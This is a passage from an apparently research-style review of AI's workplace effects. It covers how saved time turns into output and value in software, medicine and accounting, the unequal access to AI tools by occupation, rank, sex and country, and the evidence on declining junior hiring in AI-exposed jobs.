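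Developers chose when and how much to use AI, and the estimated effect depends on the method. When the researchers estimated a single average effect of adoption, their basic method gave an increase of about 42 percent. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave increases of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

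Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the company's pull request target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The extra work also included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, not just routine maintenance. None of this shows what the added code was worth. Over the nine months to April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer.

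Some of the work also moved from writers to reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company used AI for much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89 to 68 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, though it could only undo mistakes that somebody noticed.

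Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of the process by following more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

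Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made 180 percent more commits, which are saved batches of code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but put out only 30 percent more releases, meaning finished versions for people to use. The comparison was not randomized, and most of the data came from public projects, but the pattern was similar for each type of tool.

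The researchers explain the drop with a version of the O-ring idea, in which each stage combines the code from the previous stage with human work such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. With equal weights on both, invented for this illustration, output at one stage would be

Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

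where X is the amount of code coming in and H is human effort. If both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying it by 2.8, as the AI users did, raises it to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output only to 1.26 unless people did more reviewing or the reviewing itself became faster. Time saved on the first stage is therefore worth much more if programmers spend it on the later ones.

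Demirer, Musolff and Yang also measured how much people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less sharply in the Google Play Store. But total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they studied, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where faster programming could be more valuable.

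### Workers who work longer

AI could also lengthen the working day, because people who get more done in an hour may find it worthwhile to work another. At the company with the pull-request target, developers were active on 15.2 days a month after adopting AI, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. He and colleagues calculate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Pressure to meet the target may also have contributed to the late work.

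Doctors' hours show no consistent pattern. In the study of 99 providers summarised in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, users of an AI scribe spent about 46 seconds less on notes per patient than similar colleagues, but more time on records after hours. The much larger study at five health centres found no clear change outside working hours. In the Microsoft trial, which had the advantage of random assignment, people with the AI tool did less work outside regular hours. Longer days seem to occur in some workplaces rather than being a general result of using AI.

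The saved hours may be hard to see in the usual data. In Gans's model of workers who add unpaid time to tasks they enjoy, two jobs with the same automated tasks and the same paid hours can differ in how long people actually work and what they work on. Suppose an accounting clerk loves solving clients' problems and stays until seven to do more of it once software handles the invoices. The payroll would still show an eight-hour day, so the clerk would look more productive, but some of that productivity would be unpaid labour. The model does not show how common this is, but it gives researchers a reason to record actual working time as well as paid hours.

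### Comparing time, output and value

None of these studies tracks the saved hours from the task AI sped up through to something of measured value. The table lists the main results for each step.

| Study | Time saved | Output | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants (Choi and Xie) | 8.5% of time moved away from data entry | 55% more clients a week, but no clear difference in unique clients | Not measured directly |
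| Doctors (Rotenstein and colleagues) | 16 minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours | 0.49 more visits a week | $167 more revenue a month per clinician |
| Office workers (Dillon and colleagues) | 2 hours of email a week | No detected change | Not measured |
| Korean workers (Suh and Oh) | 3.8% of working time | No link with time saved | Slightly higher job satisfaction |
| One software company (He and colleagues) | Not measured | 1.46 times as many pull requests | Not measured |
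| GitHub developers (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) | Not measured | 180% more batches of code changes, 30% more releases | No rise in total use of new apps |

The effects usually get smaller from left to right, though the units differ too much for an exact comparison. Only the accountants clearly moved time from routine work to more demanding work, and their study is one of those where selection is hardest to rule out. The randomised trials give the most reliable estimates of time saved, but they provide little evidence about how people used that time.

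### What decides where the hours go

Suh and Oh attribute the Korean results largely to fixed quotas. A salaried worker who has to produce ten reports a week gains nothing extra by producing an eleventh, and the manager may expect eleven from then on, so it makes sense to rest instead. Suh and Oh think employers would need to change incentives and redesign jobs to get more output from the time saved.

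The way workers are paid can affect how they use the time they save. A doctor who earns more for each visit has a reason to see another patient, while one on a fixed salary may prefer to finish the day's notes on time. But paying for volume gives workers no extra reason to do the work that is hardest to count. An accountant who bills by the hour may lose money by working faster, unless there is other work to bill for.

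Targets seem to matter less than one might expect. When the software company announced its goal of doubling pull requests, output changed little at first, then rose as individual developers started using AI and used it more. The study by He and colleagues also found a gain of 44 percent in newer collections of code and a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones, so whatever target a manager sets, the gain seems to depend on the code developers have to work with.

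Much of the more valuable work in an office also depends on other people. In the Microsoft trial, workers could answer email faster on their own, but they could not shorten a meeting unless the others agreed. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests that AI summaries might make meetings more useful, and that people might respond by moving more work into them. If workers each save half an hour at different times of day, the savings do not give them a shared half hour to solve a problem together.

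Employers can overcome some of this by redesigning jobs. The accounting firm could take invoices off the clerk's duties, assign the clerk ten more clients and arrange training in advising them. If it only installs the software, the clerk just has less to do. A clinic can likewise change its timetable to turn 20 saved minutes into another visit, or it can leave the timetable alone and let doctors go home less tired. In the Wisconsin trial, more than half of practitioners started out with high levels of work exhaustion. Where burnout is that high, the second choice may be better for patients too, if it keeps doctors in the job.

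Finally, somebody has to want the additional work. Emergency department staff can use almost any minute they save to treat someone who is already waiting, whereas app developers have no queue of users waiting for another app. Accounting firms are probably somewhere in between, since existing clients may welcome more advice but new ones are harder to find.

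## Which workers have AI tools at work

In the American Job Quality Study, released in October 2026, 54 percent of American employees said they had not used AI at work, and 28 percent said they used it at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

Regular AI users tend to have better jobs. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) covers more than 17,000 workers and classes 41 percent of them as having "quality jobs", which offer fair pay, a safe and respectful workplace, chances to grow, a voice in decisions and a sustainable schedule. Among people who use AI at least weekly, 52 percent have such a job, compared with 32 percent of people who never use it. These figures imply that about 36 percent of workers in quality jobs use AI every week, compared with about 23 percent of other workers. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026),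 users report gains in speed and creativity. Those gains therefore go disproportionately to people who were already doing well.

The connection between job quality and AI tools doesn't show that AI improves jobs or that good employers provide more tools. Part of it comes from the definition of a quality job, which includes influence over how the employer introduces technology, so workers who help choose their firm's AI tools score higher for that alone.

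### What has to be in place before a worker uses AI

For the accounting clerk to use an AI assistant when advising clients, six things have to be true:

1. The assistant can help with some of the clerk's tasks.
2. The firm pays for it, or a free version is good enough.
3. The firm allows the clerk to use it.
4. The clerk has a suitable computer and a connection.
5. The clerk knows how to use it for this work.
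6. The clerk wants to use it.

Exposure means having suitable tasks, choice means wanting to use the tool, and access covers everything in between. Many surveys record only whether people use AI, so a "no" doesn't show why someone doesn't use it. In the table below, which uses invented figures, 27 percent of workers in every group use AI.

| Group | Have suitable tasks | Of those, have access | Of those, choose to use it | Use AI |
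|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little access | 90% | 40% | 75% | 27% |
| Few suitable tasks | 40% | 90% | 75% | 27% |
| Little interest | 90% | 75% | 40% | 27% |

Extra licences would help workers with little access to AI tools a lot, but would hardly help those with few suitable tasks. To tell the two groups apart, researchers have to ask which tools employers provide and why workers don't use them.

### Who uses AI most

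The widest gaps are between kinds of work. In June 2026 Ipsos surveyed 1,533 American adults in the workforce for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, which published the results in August as *AI at Work* (2026). Among white-collar workers, 54 percent used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21 percent of blue-collar workers. Half of workers who earned less than $50,000 and had no degree never used it at work, while 80 percent of graduates used it at least occasionally. The group's own view is clear from the report's subtitle, "Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else". But its overall figure, three in ten workers using AI weekly, is close to the 28 percent in the American Job Quality Study, and the 33-point gap between white-collar and blue-collar workers is too large to be a chance result of a small sample.

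Other surveys give more detail on pay, rank and workplace. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup's panel of more than 30,000 American employees to track AI use from 2023 to early 2026. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* has newer figures on rank. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of workers in the United States and six European countries, conducted in mid-2025 and early 2026.

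| | More use | Less use | Measure (all American) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Technology and mathematics: about 60% | Hospitality, travel and food: 15% | Several times a week (Makridis) |
| Annual pay | Above $180,000: about 46% | Below $48,000: about 19% | Several times a week (Makridis) |
| Rank | Leaders: 51% | Staff who manage nobody: 26% | A few times a week (Gallup) |
| Workplace size | More than 250 employees: 53% | Fewer than 10: 26% | Any use for the job (Bick and colleagues) |

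Bick and colleagues found that workers with a university degree were 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than those without one across the seven countries they studied. Workers aged 45 or younger were 14 points more likely to use it than older workers. Men were only 4 points more likely to use it than women on average, and no more likely in Germany.

### Why surveys give different totals

Estimates of AI use in the United States since the start of 2025 range from 7 to 78 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in how surveys word their questions.

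Estimates of how many workers use AI depend heavily on how often someone must use it to count as a user. When Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026, half had used AI in some form over the year, but only 28 percent used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. At about the same time, Bick and colleagues asked Americans "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and 43 percent said yes. Averaged over users and non-users, Americans spent 5.2 percent of their work hours using AI, or about two hours in a 40-hour week.

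Surveys of firms produce lower numbers because small firms count as much as large ones. If one firm with 900 staff uses AI and nine firms with ten staff each do not, then 10 percent of firms use it, but that firm employs 91 percent of the workers. The US Census Bureau also used to ask whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used AI only for its accounts could truthfully say no. In early 2025, 7 percent of businesses said yes. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about any business function, and 17 percent said yes. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks firms with at least ten employees which particular AI technologies they use, such as speech recognition and text generation. On that basis, 20 percent of EU firms used AI in early 2025.

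The 78 percent figure comes from a survey of senior executives that Bick and colleagues discuss. Executives may know more about what happens across a firm, but the survey seems to have included too many large firms. It also asked executives about their own use of AI first, which may have influenced their answers about the firm.

The surveys are therefore more useful for comparing groups within one survey than for estimating how many people use AI. The differences between groups are mostly in the same direction whichever question researchers ask.

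### Manual and service workers

Many manual workers don't use AI because it has little to offer them at present. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, carried out mostly in the first half of 2024. Twelve percent had used generative AI for their job, and an occupation's exposure to AI strongly predicted whether its workers had used it.

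Greater job exposure to AI raised use more among graduates, people whose work involved a lot of analysis and writing, and people with a say in decisions at work. This effect did not vary with the size of the workplace or the amount of routine work. Having a say may be rare in the United States, where few employees have real influence over technology decisions, according to JFF's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing*.

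In *The Singaporean workers who feel AI has nothing to do with them*, a 2026 article for The Straits Times, Irene Ng and three other researchers describe how low exposure to AI and poor access to it reinforce each other. Delivery riders, shop assistants and restaurant staff have few tasks that a chatbot could speed up, so their employers see no reason to give them a laptop, and without one they have less chance to experiment with AI. One of the researchers spent four months trying to recruit lower-income young adults for a study of AI and inequality. Many didn't use AI and felt they knew too little about it to take part.

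Ng and colleagues think it is rational for these workers to ignore AI while it does nothing for their current job, but they worry about the next one. Employers now expect administrative staff, who once needed only organisational skills, to use AI for scheduling and managing data, so a shop assistant who wants to move into an office may lack the experience to qualify. Ng and colleagues do not measure this effect on careers, but their argument gives a reason to care about access even in jobs with little exposure to AI.

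### What employers provide and encourage

Among people with desk jobs, access to AI tools depends heavily on the employer. Leaders are about twice as likely as staff who manage nobody to use AI frequently. In organisations that provide AI tools, Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* found that 67 percent of leaders and 46 percent of staff without management duties used them frequently, which makes leaders about one and a half times as likely to do so. The two sets of figures are a few months apart, but they suggest that unequal access explains some of the gap and leaves a good deal unexplained. Kemp attributes the rest partly to leaders doing more writing, planning and analysis.

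Employees also seem to use AI more when their managers support it. In the same organisations, 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44 percent of the others. Makridis found that employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after allowing for demographic differences and other workplace practices. Only about a quarter of employees strongly agreed that their employer had communicated such a strategy.

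Bick and colleagues found that employers' behaviour helps explain why Americans use AI more than Europeans. On average, use was 10.9 percentage points lower in the six European countries they studied. Differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 of those points. Together, these differences and whether employers encouraged workers to use AI accounted for nearly all of the gap. Workers were more likely to use AI if their employers encouraged it or provided the tools, but training did not predict use.

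These results can't show how much difference encouragement makes, because employers are likely to encourage AI where it is most useful. Employees who use AI every day are also more likely to notice that their firm has a strategy for it.

Henseke emphasizes the role of workers themselves more, citing evidence from Germany that much early use was informal and began with employees. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Henseke's data are from 2024, when anyone with a browser could try a chatbot, whether or not their employer had a policy. Bick and colleagues asked about encouragement in early 2026, when many firms had bought their own tools. Two Danish surveys recorded some of this change as it happened.

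### The Danish study of ChatGPT

For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers about a year after ChatGPT's release. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard chose occupations in which ChatGPT could halve the time at least one task takes, so a lack of suitable tasks could explain little of the difference in adoption between workers. They then linked the answers to official records of earnings and work experience.

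Across these occupations, 41 percent of workers had used ChatGPT for work, from 65 percent of marketing professionals to 12 percent of financial advisers. Younger and less experienced workers used it more, yet users had earned slightly more than non-users even before ChatGPT existed. The link with pay was weak, since among otherwise similar workers, those who earned 122 percent more were only 10 percentage points more likely to have used it.

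The gap between men and women was much larger. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 percentage points when Humlum and Vestergaard compared people in the same workplace with similar tasks, age, experience and pay. Women were about as optimistic as men about how much time the tool could save.

Some workers said ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but had no plans to use it for that task. Asked what held them back, 42 percent said they needed training and 36 percent said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9 percent feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Restrictions were more common among financial advisers and lawyers, who handle sensitive information, while teachers more often wanted training. Women mentioned training more often than men did, and restrictions less often.

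In an experiment, Humlum and Vestergaard also told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. The workers changed their estimates and still held the new ones two weeks later, but they didn't use ChatGPT any more than before. So workers probably weren't held back mainly by not knowing the benefits, though two weeks is a short time to change a habit or a company policy.

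Some workers who say they need training may simply not want to use ChatGPT. Those who had already tried it were less likely to say they needed training, but 13 percent of those who had used it and thought it could halve their working time still wanted training before using it in their job. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, men were more likely than women to sign up for instructions on using ChatGPT, even though women more often said they needed training. Offering optional materials to everyone could therefore leave the gap between men and women unchanged, or widen it.

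At that stage many Danish employers were passive or restrictive about chatbots. A year later most encouraged their use, many had in-house versions, and training was common. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which draws on two surveys covering 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, found that these investments raised use and narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. This is some of the best evidence that unequal use is partly a problem of access, since if the gaps reflected only workers' tastes, employers could hardly change them.

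### Computers, connections and differences between countries

A worker may have tasks that suit AI and an employer who doesn't object, but no computer. This is most common in poorer countries. Even within Europe, Henseke found that AI use ranged by country from under 3 percent of workers to about a quarter. Workers with suitable tasks were more likely to use AI in countries where more people regularly worked with computers, received workplace training and did analytical work. Henseke also describes a study of web traffic by Liu and Wang, which found that countries' use of generative AI varied with their digital infrastructure, education and fluency in English.

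AI use among firms is similarly divided. Bick and colleagues report that in early 2025 more than 35 percent of firms used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and fewer than 10 percent did in countries including Romania, Turkey, Poland and Greece. The leading countries have pulled further ahead. The standard deviation of national rates, a measure of their spread around the average, rose from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10 in 2025.

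The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that high-income countries with skilled workers and strong digital infrastructure will gain from AI sooner than poorer ones. It cites an estimate that AI could raise economic growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, but this forecast does not measure how many workers lack AI tools.

Even a uniform price would take a larger share of pay from workers in countries where wages are lower. A monthly subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost $20 in the United States when Bick and colleagues wrote, and about the same in Europe before tax. That is 0.5% of pay for a clerk who earns $4,000 a month and 10% for one who earns $200. If several clerks share one computer, even a free chatbot won't help them much.

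### Free, paid and company tools

People who say they use AI at work may have very different tools. In the first Danish survey, 34 percent of workers had used ChatGPT in the previous two weeks, but only 7 percent had a paid subscription, so about four in five recent users used the free version. Free versions typically limit use of the strongest models. Someone who needs help with a long document every afternoon may reach the limit before finishing.

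Company tools can cost far more than a personal subscription. The software company that set a target for pull requests was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI coding tool by April 2026, about 43 times the price of a $20 subscription. Few workers could pay that much themselves, so access at this level of spending depends almost entirely on the employer.

A company tool may also connect to the firm's data. An accounting clerk with a free chatbot can use it to improve the wording of a letter but probably isn't allowed to paste in a client's accounts. An accountant whose assistant is part of the bookkeeping system can ask it why a balance is wrong. Kemp found that 88 percent of employees who strongly agreed that AI fitted well with their systems used it frequently, compared with 55 percent of the rest.

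People with better access to AI may get better at using it. *Beyond Automation* (2025) links unequal access to strong models and reliable computers with faster learning for some groups and little lasting skill for others, but it asserts this rather than measuring it. Ng and colleagues found that less educated young workers in Singapore used AI less often and were less likely to give it clear instructions or examples, but this could come from differences in schooling as well as practice.

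The number of users also doesn't measure how much more some of them now do with AI. Makridis found that most of the growth in frequent use since 2024 came from occasional users using AI more often, not from new users. In Gallup's data, 45 percent of employees who used AI for one or two purposes said it made them more productive, compared with 90 percent of those who used it for seven or more. These figures are self-reported, and people who find AI helpful will naturally use it for more things.

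### Whether the gaps will close as AI gets cheaper

A sceptic could argue that most of these gaps reflect differences in the work people do, and that falling prices will close the rest. The first claim has a lot of support. Waiters use AI less than programmers because much of their work is physical, and 39 percent of non-users in organisations that provide AI told Gallup that it couldn't help with their work. In Korea, Suh and Oh found no clear link between pay and use once they compared workers with similar jobs and education, though gaps by age, education and sex remained.

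Women used ChatGPT less than men who did the same tasks in the same workplace, so job content doesn't explain that difference. Occupation, industry and firm size together account for only about 4 points of the 11-point gap between the United States and Europe.

No employer decides who may use AI at home, yet *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) documents a "generative AI divide" there too, so employers can't be responsible for all of the inequality. What people did online before ChatGPT helped predict who started using it, which suggests that the sceptic's point about suitable tasks also applies outside work. But employers seem to add to the differences. Bick and colleagues found that Americans were 11 to 41 percent more likely than workers in the European countries to use AI outside work, and 18 to 68 percent more likely to use it for work.

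The prediction about prices is weaker, because basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini are already free in all seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, yet large gaps exist. Lower prices could matter for workers in poorer countries and for expensive tools such as coding agents. But workers without a laptop would still need one, bank advisers would need their employer's permission to use a chatbot, and teachers would need time to learn how it works.

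Trends so far give the sceptic limited support. The gap between men and women is 4 points in recent surveys, compared with 16 in Denmark, but these figures are hard to compare because the Danish one covers highly exposed occupations and the newer one covers all jobs. Henseke found that the gap is largest in the most exposed work, so an average over all jobs will hide much of it. If women were 12 points behind men in the most exposed third of jobs and level with them in the rest, the overall gap would be 4 points.

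The gap in frequent AI use between leaders and staff without management duties grew from 8 percentage points in 2023 (17 percent against 9 percent) to 25 points in 2026, though leaders were about twice as likely to be frequent users in both years. When one group adopts a technology first, the gap in points usually widens until few people in that group are left to adopt it. The figures therefore don't prove that other staff will stay behind, and those staff may well catch up once most leaders use AI.

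Some workers don't use the AI tools their organisations make available. Of these, 46 percent told Gallup they preferred to keep working as they did, and 43 percent said they were ethically opposed to AI.

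## Whether the workers whose tasks are automated are the ones who get the tools

An accounting firm can automate a clerk's invoices, give the clerk an AI assistant, do both or do neither. The same four combinations exist in other jobs:

| | Has an AI tool | Has no AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Loses tasks to AI** | An accountant whose software classifies transactions | A support agent whose employer's chatbot answers the customers |
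| **Loses no tasks to AI** | A doctor with an AI scribe, which replaces a human note-taker | A home health aide |

In Choi and Xie's study, software took over some of the accountants' data entry. The accountants used the software themselves, so they could correct its mistakes and decide what to do with the time it saved.

Support agents often have no such control. Klinova and Korinek point out that chatbots displace agents around the world, including at major centres in the United States, India and the Philippines. Chatbots also create jobs in engineering, sales and product management, but most of these require a degree. The new jobs will probably also be fewer than the ones lost, because one chatbot developer can serve many companies.

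Other support agents do get a tool. Goldfarb, Gans and Agrawal, in *Automation versus augmentation*, describe a software company's call centre where AI suggests what to say and the agent can ignore it. An exposure index would give these agents the same score as agents whose calls go to a chatbot, but the two groups belong in different cells because of how the employer decided to use AI.

The doctor's case comes from the Wisconsin trial, where AI replaced many of the virtual scribes who took notes for doctors. The home health aide is one of the less exposed workers in Derek Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, which reports that employment in such jobs was steady or rising up to mid-2025.

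### What separate figures leave open

The argument for automation offers least to workers who lose tasks and have no tool, so it matters how many there are. Suppose that 40 percent of workers lose tasks to AI and 30 percent have AI tools. These two figures fit very different situations:

| Percentage of all workers | No overlap | Tools spread at random | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose tasks and have a tool | 0 | 12 | 30 |
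| Lose tasks and have no tool | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Lose no tasks and have a tool | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Lose no tasks and have no tool | 30 | 42 | 60 |

Among the workers who lose tasks, the share with a tool could be anything from zero to three-quarters. In general, if a share a of workers loses tasks and a share b has tools, the overlap lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

The share of workers with tools and the share who lose tasks are certain to overlap only if they add up to more than 100 percent. If 80 percent of workers had tools, for example, at least 20 percent would both have a tool and lose tasks.

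Figures for each occupation can narrow the range, but they usually measure exposure rather than lost tasks. Henseke found that people in highly exposed occupations use AI more, though the users within an occupation may be the workers who keep their tasks.

Women may be more likely than men to lose tasks to AI and less likely to have the tools. About 4.5 million French employees are in the jobs most exposed to generative AI, led by accounting, administrative and secretarial work. Nearly 63 percent of them are women, compared with 49.5 percent of all employees (Loupia, 2026, *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*). In the first Danish survey, women used ChatGPT for work much less than men in the same occupation, though this gap may not hold in French offices.

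French firms seem to be buying AI for the right departments. Genre and Parpais, writing for the French central bank, report that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. These firms could be giving every clerk an AI assistant or using a system that does the clerks' work without them.

Asking the same people about both their losses and their gains would help. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon came close to this in a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said they had received a promotion or advancement related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But 3 percent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, too few to show much about which of them also gained. Counting lost jobs also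 leaves out people who lost tasks but kept their jobs, and workers can't report jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

### What linked data would need to contain

To fill in the table, researchers would have to follow the same workers for several years and record:

- which tasks each worker did at the start;
- which of those tasks AI later took over;
- whether the worker had an AI tool and used it;
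- what the worker earned afterwards, including after leaving the firm.

Recent studies have some of the data needed to tell whether the workers whose tasks are automated get the tools. Suh and Oh asked Korean workers about their AI use and the time they spent on each task, but surveyed only people who were still employed. Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish workers' chatbot use to official earnings records, which track people across employers but don't list their tasks.

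*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses a model that separates a firm's overall productivity gain from adopting AI from the change in each type of worker's tasks. Distinguishing types of worker within a firm helps researchers more than scoring whole occupations does in finding out whether the workers whose tasks are automated get the tools, but they would still need to know who was using the AI.

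Anthropic classifies a conversation with Claude as automation if the user hands over the task and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. Some conversations fit neither category. Anthropic's data on these conversations don't show who used to do the task. If a manager with access to Claude asks it for a report that an assistant would have written, the assistant loses the work, but the conversation counts only as automation.

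### When a senior's tool does a junior's tasks

Junior staff are the best group for testing whether the workers whose tasks are automated also get the tools, because seniors have usually handed their simple work to juniors. In an invented example, a senior accountant who earns $60 an hour needs a set of accounts checked. The senior spends 10 minutes explaining the job to a junior who earns $20 an hour, the junior works on it for three hours, and the senior reviews the result for 20 minutes, which costs $90 in total. With an AI tool, the senior spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 30 minutes reviewing, which costs $40 plus the price of the software.

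The senior now spends 10 minutes longer on each set of accounts. In a study of AI users, the tool would appear to waste the senior's time, although it removed three hours of the junior's work. The Wisconsin trial offers slight evidence of this, since doctors who already had virtual scribes saved little extra time. In Gans's model, the same can happen to whole jobs, with the expert's job surviving and the less expert one disappearing.

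If this happens widely, firms that adopt AI should employ fewer juniors but not fewer seniors. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger looked for this pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using résumés and job advertisements. Their data cover 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, according to AI World. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work, and compared adopters with other firms before and after the start of 2023.

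At firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the fall came from slower hiring. The effects were largest in wholesale and retail trade, and graduates of middle-ranking universities lost more than graduates of elite or low-ranking ones.

This is the most direct evidence that AI at a firm affects juniors and seniors differently, but it doesn't show that the seniors were using AI to do the juniors' work. The decline also began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, leaving firms only a few weeks to reorganise. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from others in ways that affect junior hiring, and many firms that use AI never advertise for them.

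### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks employment by age in five groups of occupations, divided by their exposure to AI. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

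From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 set to 100). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so 19 percent is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated.

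Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The gap among young workers came from hiring rather than departures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and that the drop was at least as large where exposure was highest. Base pay showed little sign of adjusting.

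Customer service follows the same pattern by age. A chart from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, shows that employment in the occupation fell for the youngest workers but stayed fairly stable or grew for older ones. AI may be helping some older agents with calls that a new recruit would once have answered, but payroll data can't confirm this.

The researchers used the Claude data to separate automation from augmentation. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where a large share of AI use was automation, but not where a large share was augmentation. In a comparison that accounted for both measures and total AI use, one standard deviation more automation went with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, an association that weakened with age. A similar increase in augmentation went with 2.4 points more growth for workers aged 41 to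 49, and the estimate for those over 50 was also positive. In the more recent Claude data, simple comparisons of employment by augmentation gave mixed results.

One would expect this if AI does juniors' tasks while helping their seniors. It also complicates the idea that workers lose out because they lack tools. Younger people use AI more than older people, and technology workers use it more than almost anyone. Yet INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has been falling for two years in France and the United States while the value of its output has risen. INSEE thinks the adjustment is likely to affect young people entering the labour market. Even graduates who are excellent with coding agents don't benefit from a firm's licence if the firm doesn't hire graduates.

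Many may find other work. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. That could explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate but didn't change the conclusion. But less exposed jobs are less likely to come with AI tools, so some young people may be ending up in the bottom right cell of the table, with the home health aide, without ever having had a task automated.

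### Interest rates, education and remote work

Hiring in exposed jobs could have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI. Critics suggested several when the first version of the Stanford study came out in August 2025, and economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested some of these explanations by allowing for differences between occupations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

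| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this method, and the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. Education is a more serious problem because controlling for it halves the estimate, and after controlling for all three factors, the gap is no longer clearly different from zero. Employers may have hired too few graduates regardless of what AI could do.

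Education could also be part of how AI affects hiring. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of their results, distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. AI models learn from text, so they may compete most directly with people who have just finished studying. If so, controlling for education would remove some of AI's real effect from the estimate. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so education alone is a less convincing explanation.

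Other studies offer stronger support for the remote work explanation. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. AI exposure and remote work each seemed to predict a fall in the hiring of beginners when considered alone, but when they considered the two together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI largely disappeared, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking unemployment among graduates in 2026 to occupations that allow remote work.

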